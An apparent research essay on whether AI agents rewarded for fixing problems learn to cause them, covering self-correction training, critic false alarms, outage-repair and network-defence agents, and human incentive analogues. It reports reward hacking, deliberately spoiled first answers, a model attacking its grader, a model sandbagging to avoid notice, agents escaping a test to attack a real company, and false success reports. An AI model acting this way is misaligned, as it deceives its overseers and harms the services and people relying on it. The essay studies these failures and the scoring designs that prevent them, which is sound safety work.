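Tang and colleagues got better results when they generated one first draft for each chart, had the model write eight second drafts from it, and trained only on the second drafts. Because all eight started from the same first draft, none could score well by starting from a worse one. After this training, the model improved 14.4% of charts, and its first drafts still ran 91.7% of the time.

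In the photograph experiment, Mehrab and colleagues scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete miss scores 0. Their full method rewards improvement only when the final box scores higher than both the model's own first box and the box that a separate program, SAM3, found for the same picture. To test whether the SAM3 comparison was necessary, they trained a version without it, which rewarded the final box for scoring higher than the first. In that version, the overlap of the first boxes rose for a while and then fell almost to zero. With the SAM3 comparison, it stayed stable.

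The weights in the paper can be used to check whether a model gains by spoiling its first box. Overlap counts double, so a final box with an overlap of 0.8 earns 1.6, and under the full method the first box is rewarded on the same scale. Suppose SAM3's box has an overlap of 0.7, worth 1.4. A model whose first and final boxes both have an overlap of 0.8 earns 1.6 for each and nothing for improvement, for a total of 3.2. If its first box misses completely, it earns 1.6 for the final box and 0.2 for beating SAM3, for a total of 1.8, so spoiling the first box lowers its reward by 1.4.

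Without SAM3, the spoiled first box earns 1.6 for the final box and 1.6 for the improvement, which is 3.2 again. The total is the same whether the first box is good or bad, so this part of the reward gives the model no reason to keep it good or to spoil it. The paper doesn't make clear whether the first box still earned its own reward in the trial run. Mehrab and colleagues describe the run as a test of that reward as well as of the benchmark, which suggests that they may have dropped both. If so, the model would have earned 1.6 with a good first box and 3.2 with a useless one, and the collapse is what we would expect. If they kept the reward, the result is more worrying, because the first box would have collapsed even though the model gained nothing by spoiling it.

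The full method also has a gap when SAM3 finds nothing in a picture. SAM3's score then counts as zero, so the model is compared only with itself and its first box again earns no net reward. The first boxes still held up, probably because the same network draws all of them and most pictures rewarded it for drawing them well.

The rise before the fall fits the two-state model, in which creating problems becomes more attractive as natural ones become rarer. Early in training, the agent's first boxes were poor, so it could earn improvement rewards without deliberately making them worse. As its first boxes got better, they left less room for improvement, and a deliberately bad first box became the only reliable way to earn the reward. But the delay could also mean that the agent took a while to find this strategy, and one set of training curves cannot separate the two explanations.

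### Checking for the exploit, or pricing it out

Some developers now routinely check for spoiled first answers. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer when challenged. The paper says in an appendix that the exploit of spoiling the first answer "is real and has been observed in this codebase", so it requires each experiment to show that the exploit is absent. First answers did not get less accurate in the reported runs, but the paper does not count this as a success, because training made them more accurate in every version of the experiment, including one without a reward for correction.

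Their caution is sensible because a fall in accuracy is only the most obvious sign of the exploit. If general training improves most first answers while the model spoils a few, average accuracy still rises, but more slowly.

They also tested a second way of manufacturing an improvement, copying the challenger's answer. In the version without a reward for the outcome, 69.3% of final answers reproduced the challenger's. That share fell to between 39.3% and 41.9% in the rewarded versions, so copying does not explain why the rewarded models did better.

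Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, penalised every revision instead. Their model answers, judges its own answer and revises it if it finds a fault. In the training stage for revision, a correct final answer earns 1. The researchers then subtract 0.1 if the revision corrected a wrong answer, 0.3 if it left a wrong answer wrong, and 0.5 if the original answer was already right. As in the chart experiment, the first answer receives the whole reward, but a model that spoils its first answer and then corrects it now earns 0.9, compared with 1 for a model that is right at once and stops.

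The penalty for repairs does not seem to have hurt the results. Across eight benchmarks, models trained with it averaged between 0.7 and 2.6 points more than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, though the method changed other things too. Models also still have a reason to revise, since fixing a wrong answer gains them 0.9.

### Whether the models meant it, and who was hurt

Mehrab and colleagues write that their model learned to produce "deliberately poor" first predictions, and Tang and colleagues use the word "intentionally". But both groups measured an average that fell while the reward rose. Trial and error can produce this without any plan, as it did with the programmer who stopped writing tests.

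The experiments do show that the model could still write better answers. Its first drafts scored 66.7 and its second drafts 84.3, although by then it had seen its own chart or an error message. A sharper test would be to allow the model from the collapsed run only one answer and see whether it improves. Mehrab and colleagues ran this test on the model trained on their full reward, which scored 75.40 with one answer and 75.56 with the usual two. If the model from the collapsed run also did well with one answer, its behaviour would depend on the prospect of a correction, which is closer to what people mean by doing something on purpose. Even that would not show that it had reasoned about the reward.

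None of these cases involved harm outside the computer. The boat burned in a game, and the failed plotting code ran in a test program. The researchers controlled the scoring and could see the first answers, so they caught the problem, usually within the same project. In the chart experiment, a person who received only the second draft would have lost only the time it took to write the first. Acting on the first answer would have caused real harm, but no group let that happen. The cases are evidence that learning agents find this kind of incentive, sometimes within a single training run, but claims about the damage need a separate argument.

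### Faults that are not there

A model can also earn a reward for correction by faking a problem, claiming that a sound answer has a fault. Researchers train models as critics that judge their own answers or those of others. If a critic earned a point for each fault it reported and nobody checked the reports, it would do best to find fault with every answer. The remedy seems simple, since a developer who knows the right answers can reward accurate verdicts instead.

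In the first stage of training, Han and colleagues gave each model a point for correctly judging whether its own answer was right or wrong. Before training, the models approved far too many wrong answers. One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, approved 93% of its right answers, but most of the answers it approved were wrong. After training, the share of accurate verdicts rose from 56% to 87%.

False alarms rose too. The trained model reported a fault in 24% of its right answers, up from 7%. The rate rose from 12% to 35% in a smaller model and from 38% to 45% in a third. These percentages are rough because they are averages over several sets of mathematics problems, some so hard that the models got very few right, but the rate rose in all three models.

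The critic lost a point for calling a correct answer wrong, so the reward gave it no incentive to invent faults. But a critic that is unsure of an answer still scores higher on average by calling it wrong whenever it is more likely wrong than right, and these models got only about a third of the problems right. Many correct answers will look doubtful to such a critic, and it does best to reject them. Rewarding accurate verdicts therefore removes the incentive to invent faults but not the false reports, and someone who reads only the reports cannot tell whether the critic was guessing or making things up.

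A false report of a fault can also lead to a real one, as when a mechanic replaces a working sensor and damages the wiring. When Kumar and colleagues told a Gemini model without SCoRe training that its solution might contain an error, it changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of the problems and a wrong answer to a right one on only 4.6%. Nobody had rewarded it for finding faults. After SCoRe training, which subtracted 10 points each time the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, the 15.8% fell to 1.4%.

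## Could an AI system rewarded for handling crises learn to cause them?

Nobody was relying on the first answers that the chart and photograph models spoiled. Developers are now building agents on similar models for work where a spoiled first step would do real harm, such as restoring a failed web service. The worry that such an agent could learn to cause the crises it handles is justified only if five claims are all true.

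1. The agent's reward rises when it resolves a crisis, and does not fall by as much when a crisis begins.
2. The agent can cause crises, or can allow ones that it could have prevented.
3. Training or planning leads the agent to do so.
4. Nobody traces the crisis back to the agent.
5. The agent has no cheaper way to earn the same reward, such as faking a crisis.

### What the score counts

Designers can choose a score under which an agent never gains from a crisis. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 25 specialists who train agents to defend computer networks, gives an example of a typical score. The agent loses 2 points when an attacker gets into a computer and 1 point when it restores one, and gains 0.1 for making no intervention. An agent that allowed a break-in and then restored the computer would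 lose about 3 points, whereas two steps without intervening would earn it 0.2. The score depends on the network's condition and also penalizes each repair, so the agent has no reason to let an attack happen.

In tests for agents that deal with software outages, the tester supplies a broken system, or records from one, and the agent passes by repairing the fault or finding its cause. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 such tests, including its own. Only one fully covers the case in which nothing is wrong and the agent should leave the system alone, and another covers it in part. In the other eleven, the agent never earns anything when the system is healthy.

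People's ratings can have the same effect. A customer may thank the agent for restoring service after an hour-long outage, but would have no reason to thank it if the service had never failed.

Rating an agent on the share of incidents it resolves, rather than the number, still rewards it for causing incidents, provided they are easier to fix than the natural ones. Suppose 20 incidents arise in a month and the agent resolves 12 of them, or 60%. If it causes five more that it knows how to fix, it resolves 17 out of 25, or 68%. Its average repair time probably improves too, because it already knows what caused those five.

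### What a repair agent can break

A simulated network defender usually has no way to start an attack. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders in two simulators. In the simpler one, Yawning Titan, the defender can scan the network, restore a computer and, in an extended version, place a decoy. It cannot start an attack under any scoring rule, just as the agent in the two-square vacuum world cannot make a mess, but it can allow an attack, for instance by scanning when it should be restoring a computer.

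An agent that repairs software has more freedom, because permission to change a setting also lets it change the setting wrongly. Fu and colleagues gave ten AI models 3,000 attempts at repairing 20 outages. In 448 of the failed attempts, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not allow it to touch, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. In 329 attempts, the agent carried out every step of the correct repair but still failed a safety check, most often because it then undid the repair. Some agents, for example, fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it too far. These were mistakes, since they made the agent fail, but the same ability would let an agent break a working service as a learned strategy.

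Owners can narrow an agent's permissions. Fu and colleagues gave their agent no general credentials and let it read the logs but not alter them. Even so, in an earlier version of the tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 managed to run its own code on the machine that did the grading. The researchers had left out some of the criteria for submitting a repair, and the agent attacked the grader instead of finishing the task. Dharna and colleagues consider models trained by reinforcement learning exceptionally prone to breaking the limits that developers set. Tighter permissions still remove many ways of causing an outage, but they don't prevent an agent from allowing one by ignoring a warning.

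### Learning it by trial and error

For an AI system to learn to cause crises, training would have to reinforce a sequence that starts with damage and ends with a reward. In the chart experiment, the model lost nothing by doing the damage and got its reward at once, whereas an agent that breaks a real service loses something now and gains later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners in that position in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean changes that a learner causes in its own future inputs, as when a program that recommends posts makes its users' clicks easier to predict.

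In one test, a learner chose at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a whole point. Always cooperating earned 0 points per step, and always defecting earned −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should have defected every time, and simple learners mostly did. Then the researchers trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These groups often learned to cooperate, because learners that cooperated raised their own later rewards, scored better and were copied more.

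One standard method, Q-learning, sometimes went wrong even without such selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its choice at each step usually matched its previous one, so it attributed the point it had earned by cooperating earlier to cooperating now.

Cooperating in this test hurts nobody, but like creating a problem in order to solve it, it means accepting a loss now for a reward at the next step. The result suggests that limiting how far ahead an agent's reward reaches may not rule out sabotage. A company that ran twenty repair agents and kept those with the most resolved incidents would be selecting in the same way, even if none of the agents learned anything.

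Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found behavior closer to harm in a language model. They took a small, safety-trained model from Meta and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user is deciding whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. A simulated user who goes ahead enjoys it and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and many more users went ahead.

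Here a model caused a harmful event because the event raised its later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and the model did not go on to repair anything. Still, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training across their four settings. In another of these, where a chatbot talks to users about personal troubles, the model learned to pick out the users who rewarded bad advice and behave well with everyone else, even when only 2% of users rewarded it. An agent that caused outages only where doing so was rewarded would be hard to catch by sampling its work.

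Later work gives partial support. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), agents whose actions change their later inputs have continual chances to exploit small flaws in what their designers asked for. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a model on whole conversations with a simulated user, so that its own replies shaped what came next. The score used in training kept rising while quality on a separate test rose and then fell. However, some of the tricks the model found, such as asking several questions at once, also appeared in training on single replies. Those tricks earn reward immediately, so they don't show that the model learned to set up its own later opportunities.

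There are good reasons to doubt that trial and error could teach an agent to cause a real crisis. Serious outages are too rare to train on, so developers plant faults in simulations. In the two-state model, an agent gains from creating a problem only when problems are scarce. An agent in training meets a fault in every run and gets a single pass for fixing it, so it has nothing to gain from causing a second one. Problems become scarce enough to make sabotage worthwhile only after deployment, when the agent has often stopped learning.

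Behavior learned in simulation may also fail to carry over. Hicks and colleagues warn that agents trained in crude simulators can learn quirks of the simulator and then act poorly and unpredictably on a real network. But this failure would protect the owner only from agents that are not much use, because an agent whose repair skills carry over could keep its bad habits too.

Finally, an agent may be rewarded for fixing a problem long after causing it. Bates and colleagues' runs lasted 100 steps and Fu and colleagues gave each agent an hour, and ordinary training cannot connect a reward with something the agent did in an earlier run. It could not teach an agent to skip maintenance so that a server fails six months later. But an agent could change a setting and change it back ten minutes later within a single hour-long run.

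The strength of these objections depends on how the developer trains its models. Williams and colleagues point out that some companies already retrain their models on feedback from deployment. If a company retrained an agent every month on the incidents that agent had resolved, the agent would learn from real crises, under the real incentive, in the period when crises are scarce.

### Working out what the score rewards

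An agent that can plan doesn't have to discover sabotage by chance, because it could work out what its developer scores and act to raise the score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested how far models behave this way. They used snapshots of OpenAI's model o3, taken at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

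A model that serves its grader, the program that scores its work, behaves like one that serves its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer prefers. To tell the two apart, researchers trained two copies of a snapshot, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other's swapped these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model might recognise the same claim in a prompt as a test. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

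A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 points to 78 over the training run, so the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Before reading any documents, the late snapshot broke the promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing, so the documents' main effect was to make it honest when honesty seemed to be rewarded.

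Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from other developers. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos accessed a set of correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its aim was to avoid notice, not to earn a reward for improving the work.

Breaking a promise is still very different from causing an outage. The o3 snapshots only had to choose between two options they were given. An agent that wanted more incidents to resolve would have to think of causing one, choose a fault it could fix, and fix it before anyone else did. None of these experiments gave a model that opportunity. A model that follows its grader would also avoid sabotage where it believed the grader punishes it, but only as long as it expected someone to check.

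Alex Turner, an AI researcher, raised a more basic doubt in 2022. A model can reliably act in ways that earn high reward without any idea of reward, much as an animal can eat well without knowing about calories. Højmark and colleagues accept this, and therefore treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the kind of task. Their results apply to coding tasks and to the snapshots they tested. Turner's point weakens the case for a scheming repair agent, but an agent could still learn to cause problems by trial and error, just as the programmer with the bug bonus stopped writing tests without aiming at the bonus.

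A model that plans can act on a belief about what its owner counts without further training, so it is less reassuring here that deployed models often don't learn. A monthly report that ranks agents by resolved incidents could be enough to create such a belief, even if nobody uses the report to retrain anything.

### Habits of gaming that spread

A model might also come to commit sabotage by extending a habit it learned elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. They measured how far each model's coding style shifted towards what the grader liked according to the documents, even in details such as the choice of quotation marks. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the cheating one. Learning to cheat on tests had made the model more responsive to its grader in general.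 Højmark and colleagues also cite a November 2025 paper in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on open reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training.

Cheating on tests can cause harm outside the laboratory. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment and attacked a real company. They apparently did so because of how the test was scored, not to create a problem they could then fix. *Breaking Bad* (2026), a study of what happens inside models before they cheat, describes the agents' test as effectively impossible. It also identifies an internal signal that grows with the number of failures a model has met, but not with the time a test took, and connects such states to cheating.

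If that is right, a repair agent is most likely to cheat when its repairs keep failing. Fu and colleagues similarly wrote that, while they were developing their tasks, agents often showed signs of frustration in impossible environments. But an agent that cannot fix one fault gains little by adding another, and would do better to persuade the checker that it had fixed the first. The evidence that habits of gaming spread is fairly strong, but it is mostly a reason to expect fake repairs rather than new faults.

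### Whether anyone traces the cause

Computers can record the commands that software agents run. Fu and colleagues had a usable record of the agent's actions for 2,967 of their 3,000 attempts, a more complete record than arson investigators can expect. If an agent breaks a service by changing a setting, a log probably shows the change and its time, but if the agent only ignored a warning, the log contains no command that reveals it.

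Someone still has to interpret the log, and judges can disagree. Fu and colleagues asked four AI models to look for signs of cheating in the repair attempts. On the 2,272 attempts that all four judged, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. Some of the disagreement came from the judges' instructions, and whether an agent cheated is a vaguer question than whether its command brought a service down. Even so, an owner who relies on one AI judge could miss most of what another would report.

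The agent may also be the one that explains the incident. Fu and colleagues cite the ORCA-bench test, in which the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. Letting the same agent fix outages and write the reports on them puts it in the position of John Orr, who investigated arson in the city where he was setting fires. An agent that caused an outage could benefit from this without lying, since an honest mistake about the cause would protect it just as well.

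### Cheaper ways to earn the reward

Causing a real outage is usually a laborious way to earn a reward for repair, and a system that games its score will probably take a shorter route whenever one is available. In another setting that Williams and colleagues built, a user asks an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so the model learned to claim in one sentence that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

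Better checks block shortcuts such as claiming a repair that didn't happen. Fu and colleagues built a version of one task in which an outside process broke the database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 attempts the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, and measurements of the running system showed that all 11 reports were false. The agents were apparently mistaken rather than lying, because each had run a test that happened to succeed between two breakdowns, but the same measurements would also have caught a lie.

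If an owner checks repairs and rewards only real ones, an agent could shift from faking faults to creating them. Measuring how often things break, as well as whether the agent fixes them, would remove the advantage of creating faults.

### Response to software outages

Incident-Arena is a good guide to how testers scored outage agents in 2026, though a vendor may train its own product on something else. In it, Fu and colleagues run full applications, including an online shop and a copy of the chat service Slack, on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. They plant one or more faults, send in simulated traffic and give the agent an hour. After the agent stops, they measure errors and response times for three minutes under fresh traffic. They also restart the repaired service or set off the fault again. Finally, they check that the data are intact and that the agent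 changed only what the task allowed. The agent must pass every check to succeed. GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in 59% of its attempts.

An agent gains nothing under this score by breaking something and then fixing it, because each attempt earns at most one pass and any forbidden change forfeits it. The restart also guards against prolonging a problem. In 782 failed attempts, the repair was in place when the agent stopped but did not survive a restart or the next trigger. Under ITBench, an older test, an outage counts as resolved when its alert clears, so some of those repairs could have passed. If an owner paid an agent each time it cleared a recurring alert, the agent would earn more from repairs that lasted an hour than from repairs that lasted a year.

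Fu and colleagues tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, using the same software that programmers use for writing code, but did not train the models themselves. Such an agent brings habits from its general training and has probably had few chances to learn from experience that causing outages is rewarded. Trouble is therefore more likely to come from a model working out what its owner measures, or from a habit of gaming the scoring that it picked up on coding tasks.

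Of the five claims, those about the reward and the agent's abilities easily hold in this work. An owner makes both true, perhaps without noticing, by rewarding the agent for the number of incidents it resolves and letting it change settings. Nobody has shown that a model would then cause incidents to earn the reward. If one did, the logs would often reveal it, provided that someone other than the agent read them.

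### Network defence

Researchers commonly train network defenders from scratch by reinforcement learning, so trial and error matters more here. Bates and colleagues ran each defender through 100-step battles in which the attacker struck nine times in ten and never failed. All five scoring rules they compared depended at least partly on how many computers the attacker held, and none rewarded restoring a computer. The most successful rule gave the defender a point whenever the network was clean and subtracted one when the attacker held every computer. Under that rule the attacker held 2.0 computers on average, compared with 6.2 under a more elaborate rule that penalized each compromised computer and each costly action.

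These defenders were not rewarded for resolving attacks and could not launch them, so neither of the first two claims about creating problems applies to them. The remaining risk is that simulators usually score the network only at the end of each step. If the attacker takes a computer and the defender restores it within the same step, the score is the same as if nothing had happened. Bates and colleagues describe a step in which the attacker held three computers at one point but only two at the end. They propose counting the larger number, because the standard score is the same for a defender that keeps attackers out and one that lets them in and removes them before the step ends.

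This blind spot makes the defender indifferent to a brief break-in, but a small extra reward would give it a reason to allow one. Suppose that, to speed up learning, a designer added half a point for each restoration to the point for a clean network at the end of the step. A defender that let the attacker in and restored the computer at once would then earn 1.5 points a step, while one that kept the attacker out would earn 1. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to avoid extra rewards of this kind where they can, because such rewards may assign unintended values to network states.

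Hicks and colleagues also recommend training defenders against attackers that learn, which would make the exercise more realistic. If a developer used one model for both sides, the defender would gain indirect access to the attacker's moves, much as the self-correcting models supplied the errors they then fixed. Using separate models with separate rewards would prevent this.

Few of these agents have been used outside the simulator. Hicks and colleagues describe a British programme that moved one to a real system with some success, though it took a good deal of engineering. A commercial defender might be scored very differently, for instance on the number of attacks it stops in a month, and might be able to open and close connections on a live network. Both claims that fail in the simulator could then hold.

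### Recorded cases

A search of research preprints found no recorded case of an AI system causing a real incident in order to resolve it. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because such a case would more likely appear in the news or in a company's incident files.

An AI system that had learned to cause crises would also be hard to recognise. Fu and colleagues saw agents raise a connection limit too far after fixing it. If an agent did this on a live service, noticed the errors and lowered the limit again, the owner would see a mistake and a prompt repair. The record of that one incident would look the same if training had made the mistake more likely because a repair usually followed it.

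## Rewarding prevention, and what goes wrong with that

The owner of a web service may never learn whether its repair agent caused an outage by mistake or from a habit that rewards for past repairs had reinforced. The owner can still weaken that habit by rewarding prevention. People seldom do this because prevention is hard to see. A mechanic who repairs an engine can show the customer the broken part, but a car that kept running because he changed a belt in time looks like one that was never going to break down.

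### Why repair earns more than prevention

Voters can reward a government for spending on disaster preparedness or on relief, so election results can be used to compare the two rewards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending in almost every American county with the county's votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning. They estimated how spending in the three years before each election changed the vote for the president's party, after controlling for each county's usual leanings, the national result and the party's previous vote share.

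Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person added about 0.77 percentage points to the incumbent president's party's share of the vote in a county, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote, and the best estimate was slightly below zero.

Yet preparedness was the better use of the money. By their estimate, each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one presidential term and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error around the $7 runs from about $1.60 to $13, so even the low end exceeds the dollar spent, though additional projects might have done less good than the ones the government chose. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent about $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) puts preparedness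 at only 3% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010.

Voters may fail to reward disaster preparedness because they cannot see a flood that didn't happen, but Healy and Malhotra's findings suggest another explanation. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but showed no response to relief that paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris. Anyone can see a cleared street, so voters may have been rewarding the president only for money they received themselves. If so, preparedness spending would win few votes even if everyone noticed it, because most of it pays for public works. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not check how many voters had heard of the projects.

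Voters say they want prevention. In a survey reported in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69% preferred it to relief and 20% preferred relief. People can say this without giving anything up, but Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, who ran the survey, also found in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that ballot measures on disaster prevention pass as often as other ballot measures. They suggest that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it. Relief follows an event already in the news, while politicians who underestimate the public's interest in prevention may not publicize what they do to prevent disasters.

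*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters who are fully rational, and not short-sighted, keep re-electing politicians who they know spend too little on prevention. The model assumes that politicians know their own motives and voters do not. Similarly, a car owner whose mechanic recommends a new filter can't tell whether the mechanic wants to prevent a breakdown or sell a filter. Paying for each act of prevention would make this worse, since the mechanic could then be paid for filters that prevent nothing.

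Firms often reward repair with promotion. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. Workers who fall behind can raise output at once by skipping maintenance, because the machines keep running. The machines deteriorate months later, when few people connect the decline with the skipped maintenance.

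Managers then mistake skipped maintenance for harder work. In one of the paper's examples, a manager needs six more hours of work a week from each person and puts pressure on the staff. Each person finds two hours by cutting breaks and four by dropping maintenance and training. The manager sees only the six extra hours, concludes that people had been idling, and applies more pressure next time.

As breakdowns become routine, the firm comes to depend on people who can rescue a production line or a late project, and it promotes them. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen this way. Such people tend to promote others like themselves, so selection reinforces the incentive. Nobody in these accounts planted a fault, but the firms allowed problems that they could have prevented. Repenning and Sterman saw the pattern in almost every organization they studied. However, they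 chose firms that were trying to improve, and such firms may have had more trouble than most.

### Paying for the absence of problems

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for every hour without a problem, so that creating one reduces its total reward. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, tested rewards of this kind in Yawning Titan, the simple network-defence simulator they also used in their later work. The first reward gave the defender a point for each step that ended with no computer under the attacker's control. Another took away a point for each computer the attacker controlled at the end of a step, and a third took away a point only when the attacker controlled them all.

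The researchers used networks of 2 to 50 computers and let either the attacker or the defender move first in each step. For every combination of reward, network size and order of play, they trained 25 defenders and tested each one in 1,000 battles.

All three rewards miss any break-in that the defender undoes before the step ends, as described earlier. The researchers therefore kept a separate score, which counted the computers the attacker held after every action. The table gives the average scores for two network sizes, and lower is better.

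| Who moves first | Computers | Point for a clean network | Penalty per computer lost | Penalty for losing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 10 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 6.15 |
| Attacker | 50 | 0.90 | 7.68 | 19.72 |
| Defender | 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 6.10 |
| Defender | 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 | 26.48 |
| Defender, with decoys | 10 | 0 | 1.48 | 6.84 |
| Defender, with decoys | 50 | 1.36 | 8.42 | 24.33 |

When the attacker moves first, the defender can't stop it from taking a computer. The attacker strikes in nine steps out of ten, so the best possible average is 0.9, and defenders that earned a point for a clean network reached it at every size. Such a defender undoes about 90 break-ins in 100 steps and collects all 100 points. A defender whose network nobody attacked would also collect 100 points, and only the separate score would differ.

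The same reward, a point for a clean network, worked badly when the defender moved first and had no decoys. The attacker then had the last move, so the network could end a step clean only if the attacker rested, which it did one time in ten. On networks of ten or more computers, defenders learned more from the penalty for each computer lost. The reward for a clean network did teach prevention when defenders had decoys, which are fake targets that draw off an attack before it leads to a break-in. Those defenders kept the attacker out entirely on networks of up to 20 computers.

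The penalty for losing every computer did worst in most of the tests. It doesn't apply as long as the defender keeps one computer. Bates and colleagues (2026) add that total losses become rarer as the defence improves, so the defender has less and less to learn from. They advise against any simple reward that depends only on failures. A human safety team has the same problem if its manager judges it by accidents, because a year without accidents gives it little evidence of which precautions worked.

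The 2026 paper also tested defenders when the order of play was uncertain, as it would be in a real attack. In a network of 50 computers, the attacker held 18 on average under the best reward, which gave a point for a clean network and a penalty for losing everything. Under the other four rewards, the attacker held between 27 and 33.

In a more detailed simulation of a company network, Bates and colleagues compared the point for a clean network with the simulator's standard reward, which has many separate penalties. When defenders earned the point, attackers gained full control of a machine in the most sensitive part of the network an average of 0.33 times a battle, compared with 8.12 under the standard reward. But attackers disrupted the main server more often, 0.28 times a battle compared with 0.03. The defender loses the same point whether the attacker holds one ordinary machine or the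 main server, which may explain why it guarded the server less well.

These results depend partly on conditions that a real owner may not have. Each battle started with a clean network, so the defender began in the state that earns the reward. A defender put in charge of an infected network might rarely see that state while learning. Bates and colleagues also point out that their separate score relies on the simulator's knowledge of which computers the attacker controls, which is unavailable on a real network. The owner of a real network can reward only the absence of detected problems.

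### Hiding problems, not looking, and bad luck

An agent that loses money or standing for each known problem can gain by hiding problems as well as by preventing them. In all the organizations that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers routinely hid serious design faults from their managers because they feared punishment. Engineers at one firm had the motto "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution". Those at another called their weekly progress meetings the "liars' club", because each hoped that a colleague would have to admit a fault first. The firms discovered the faults late, when fixing them cost far more.

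Some American employers offer a team a bonus or a prize if nobody reports an injury for a set period. A worker who reports a cut hand may then lose the prize for the whole team. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies of whether safety incentives affect how many injuries workers report, and neither found a link. Experts and industry officials nevertheless told the office that rewards for low injury rates may discourage reporting.

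Two studies are not enough to dismiss the worry. Injury records alone can't settle it either, because a fall in reported injuries could mean that work became safer or that workers reported fewer of their injuries. Serious injuries are harder to hide than minor ones, so if reports of sprains fall by half while the number of broken bones stays the same, concealment is the more likely explanation.

Even an agent that hides nothing can keep its record clean by not looking for intrusions. Scanning a network takes time and may turn up an intrusion that counts against the defender. This may not matter in a simulator, where the designer can score intrusions that the defender never noticed. Hicks and colleagues warn designers against training agents on "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised computers, that no monitoring tool could reliably produce. The lack of reliable information also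 affects pay, because an owner who learns of intrusions only from the defender's reports is rewarding it for reporting none.

An agent can also avoid problems by stopping the activity that causes them, for example by leaving a machine switched off so that it never breaks. Hicks and colleagues want simulators to include ordinary users because, without them, a defender may learn to protect the network by disrupting normal traffic. A reward for avoiding problems therefore needs to count useful work as well, for example by crediting each hour in which the machine is both running and in good condition.

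A bonus for avoiding problems can also be unfair to honest agents, since some problems arise however careful they are. Suppose that careful agents have one problem a year on average and careless agents have two, at random times. About 37% of careful agents and 14% of careless ones would then earn a bonus for a year without problems. The bonus also gives an agent that has a problem in January no reason to take care for the rest of the year.

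Counting problems over more machines makes it easier to tell careful agents from careless ones. If each agent looks after ten such machines, careful agents have 10 problems a year on average and careless ones 20. A bonus for 15 or fewer would go to about 95% of careful agents and 16% of careless ones. But someone who looks after a single reactor or a single ward can't do this.

### Charges and fixed baselines

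An owner can keep paying the agent a fee for each repair but also charge it for every problem that begins, whatever the cause, which cancels the gain from creating problems. If the charge equals the fee, an agent that reports a problem and fixes it breaks even, so it gains nothing by fixing the problem in secret. A plain reward for the absence of problems, or a plain penalty for each one, would give the agent a reason to hide them.

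The agent still gains by hiding problems that it can't or doesn't want to fix. The owner may also miss the start of some problems but pay for every repair, which would make creating problems profitable again. To prevent this, the owner can treat every repair claim as proof that a problem began and deduct the charge then. A blameless agent still loses money to bad luck, as calculated earlier.

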